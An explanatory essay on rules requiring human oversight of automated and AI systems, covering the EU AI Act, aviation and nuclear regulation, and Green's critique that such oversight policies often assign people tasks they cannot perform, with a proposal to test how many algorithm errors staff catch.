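The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

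These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that includes a category called human-AI teaming. The simpler form is cooperation, in which the person and machine divide the tasks according to a fixed pattern. In collaboration, they share an understanding of the situation and can change the division in real time, which is dynamic function allocation. The agency asks designers to support that shared understanding. The guidance is not binding, and in November 2025 the agency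 opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires an applicant for a nuclear plant licence to describe how the plant's design assigns each safety function to people, automation or physical features that work without either. Operators must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from where they are. The applicant also needs approved programmes to train operators, examine them and keep them proficient. These rules belong to a licensing route that took effect in April 2026 and that Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes as optional.

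Nuclear regulators still lack detailed guidance on allocation that changes during operation. Dickerson and colleagues cite an evaluation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing adaptive automation, which found it adequate for monitoring and failure detection but not for triggers, the design of the different allocations or the operator's changing role. The commission's main document on function allocation dates from 2012, and much of its technical basis on the subject dates from 1983.

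### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies often give people a job they cannot do. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defined it.

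Green finds that these seven documents treat three things as part of meaningful oversight, and he cites evidence against each. The first is that overseers are free to disagree with the machine, but people often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The second is that overseers understand the machine, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. The third is that overseers weigh all the relevant information, but people still rely too much on the machine even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

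Green's larger worry is that the rules make matters worse. An agency may adopt a poor algorithm because it believes a person will catch the errors, and then blame that person when she doesn't. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the public should be able to review and approve the case before the agency goes ahead.

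The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using AI usually did better than people without it. Most of his evidence also concerns advice on individual cases, so it doesn't show how well people take over a function. But he is right that having a person in the process is not in itself evidence of safety, and the road record supports this.

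His criticism of the 2021 proposal also applies to the final AI Act, which requires effective oversight but doesn't say what share of errors an overseer must catch. Making the overseer aware of over-reliance may not prevent it. The nuclear requirement for an immediate shutdown is more realistic because starting a shutdown is much easier than checking every decision the automation makes, although the operator still has to notice that something is wrong.

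A regulator could meet much of Green's objection by asking agencies to measure how many of an algorithm's errors their staff catch. Before an agency used an algorithm to recommend decisions on benefits, for example, it would slip known errors into the caseload of ordinary staff and publish the share they caught. If they caught only half, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was safe enough even with half of its errors missed.
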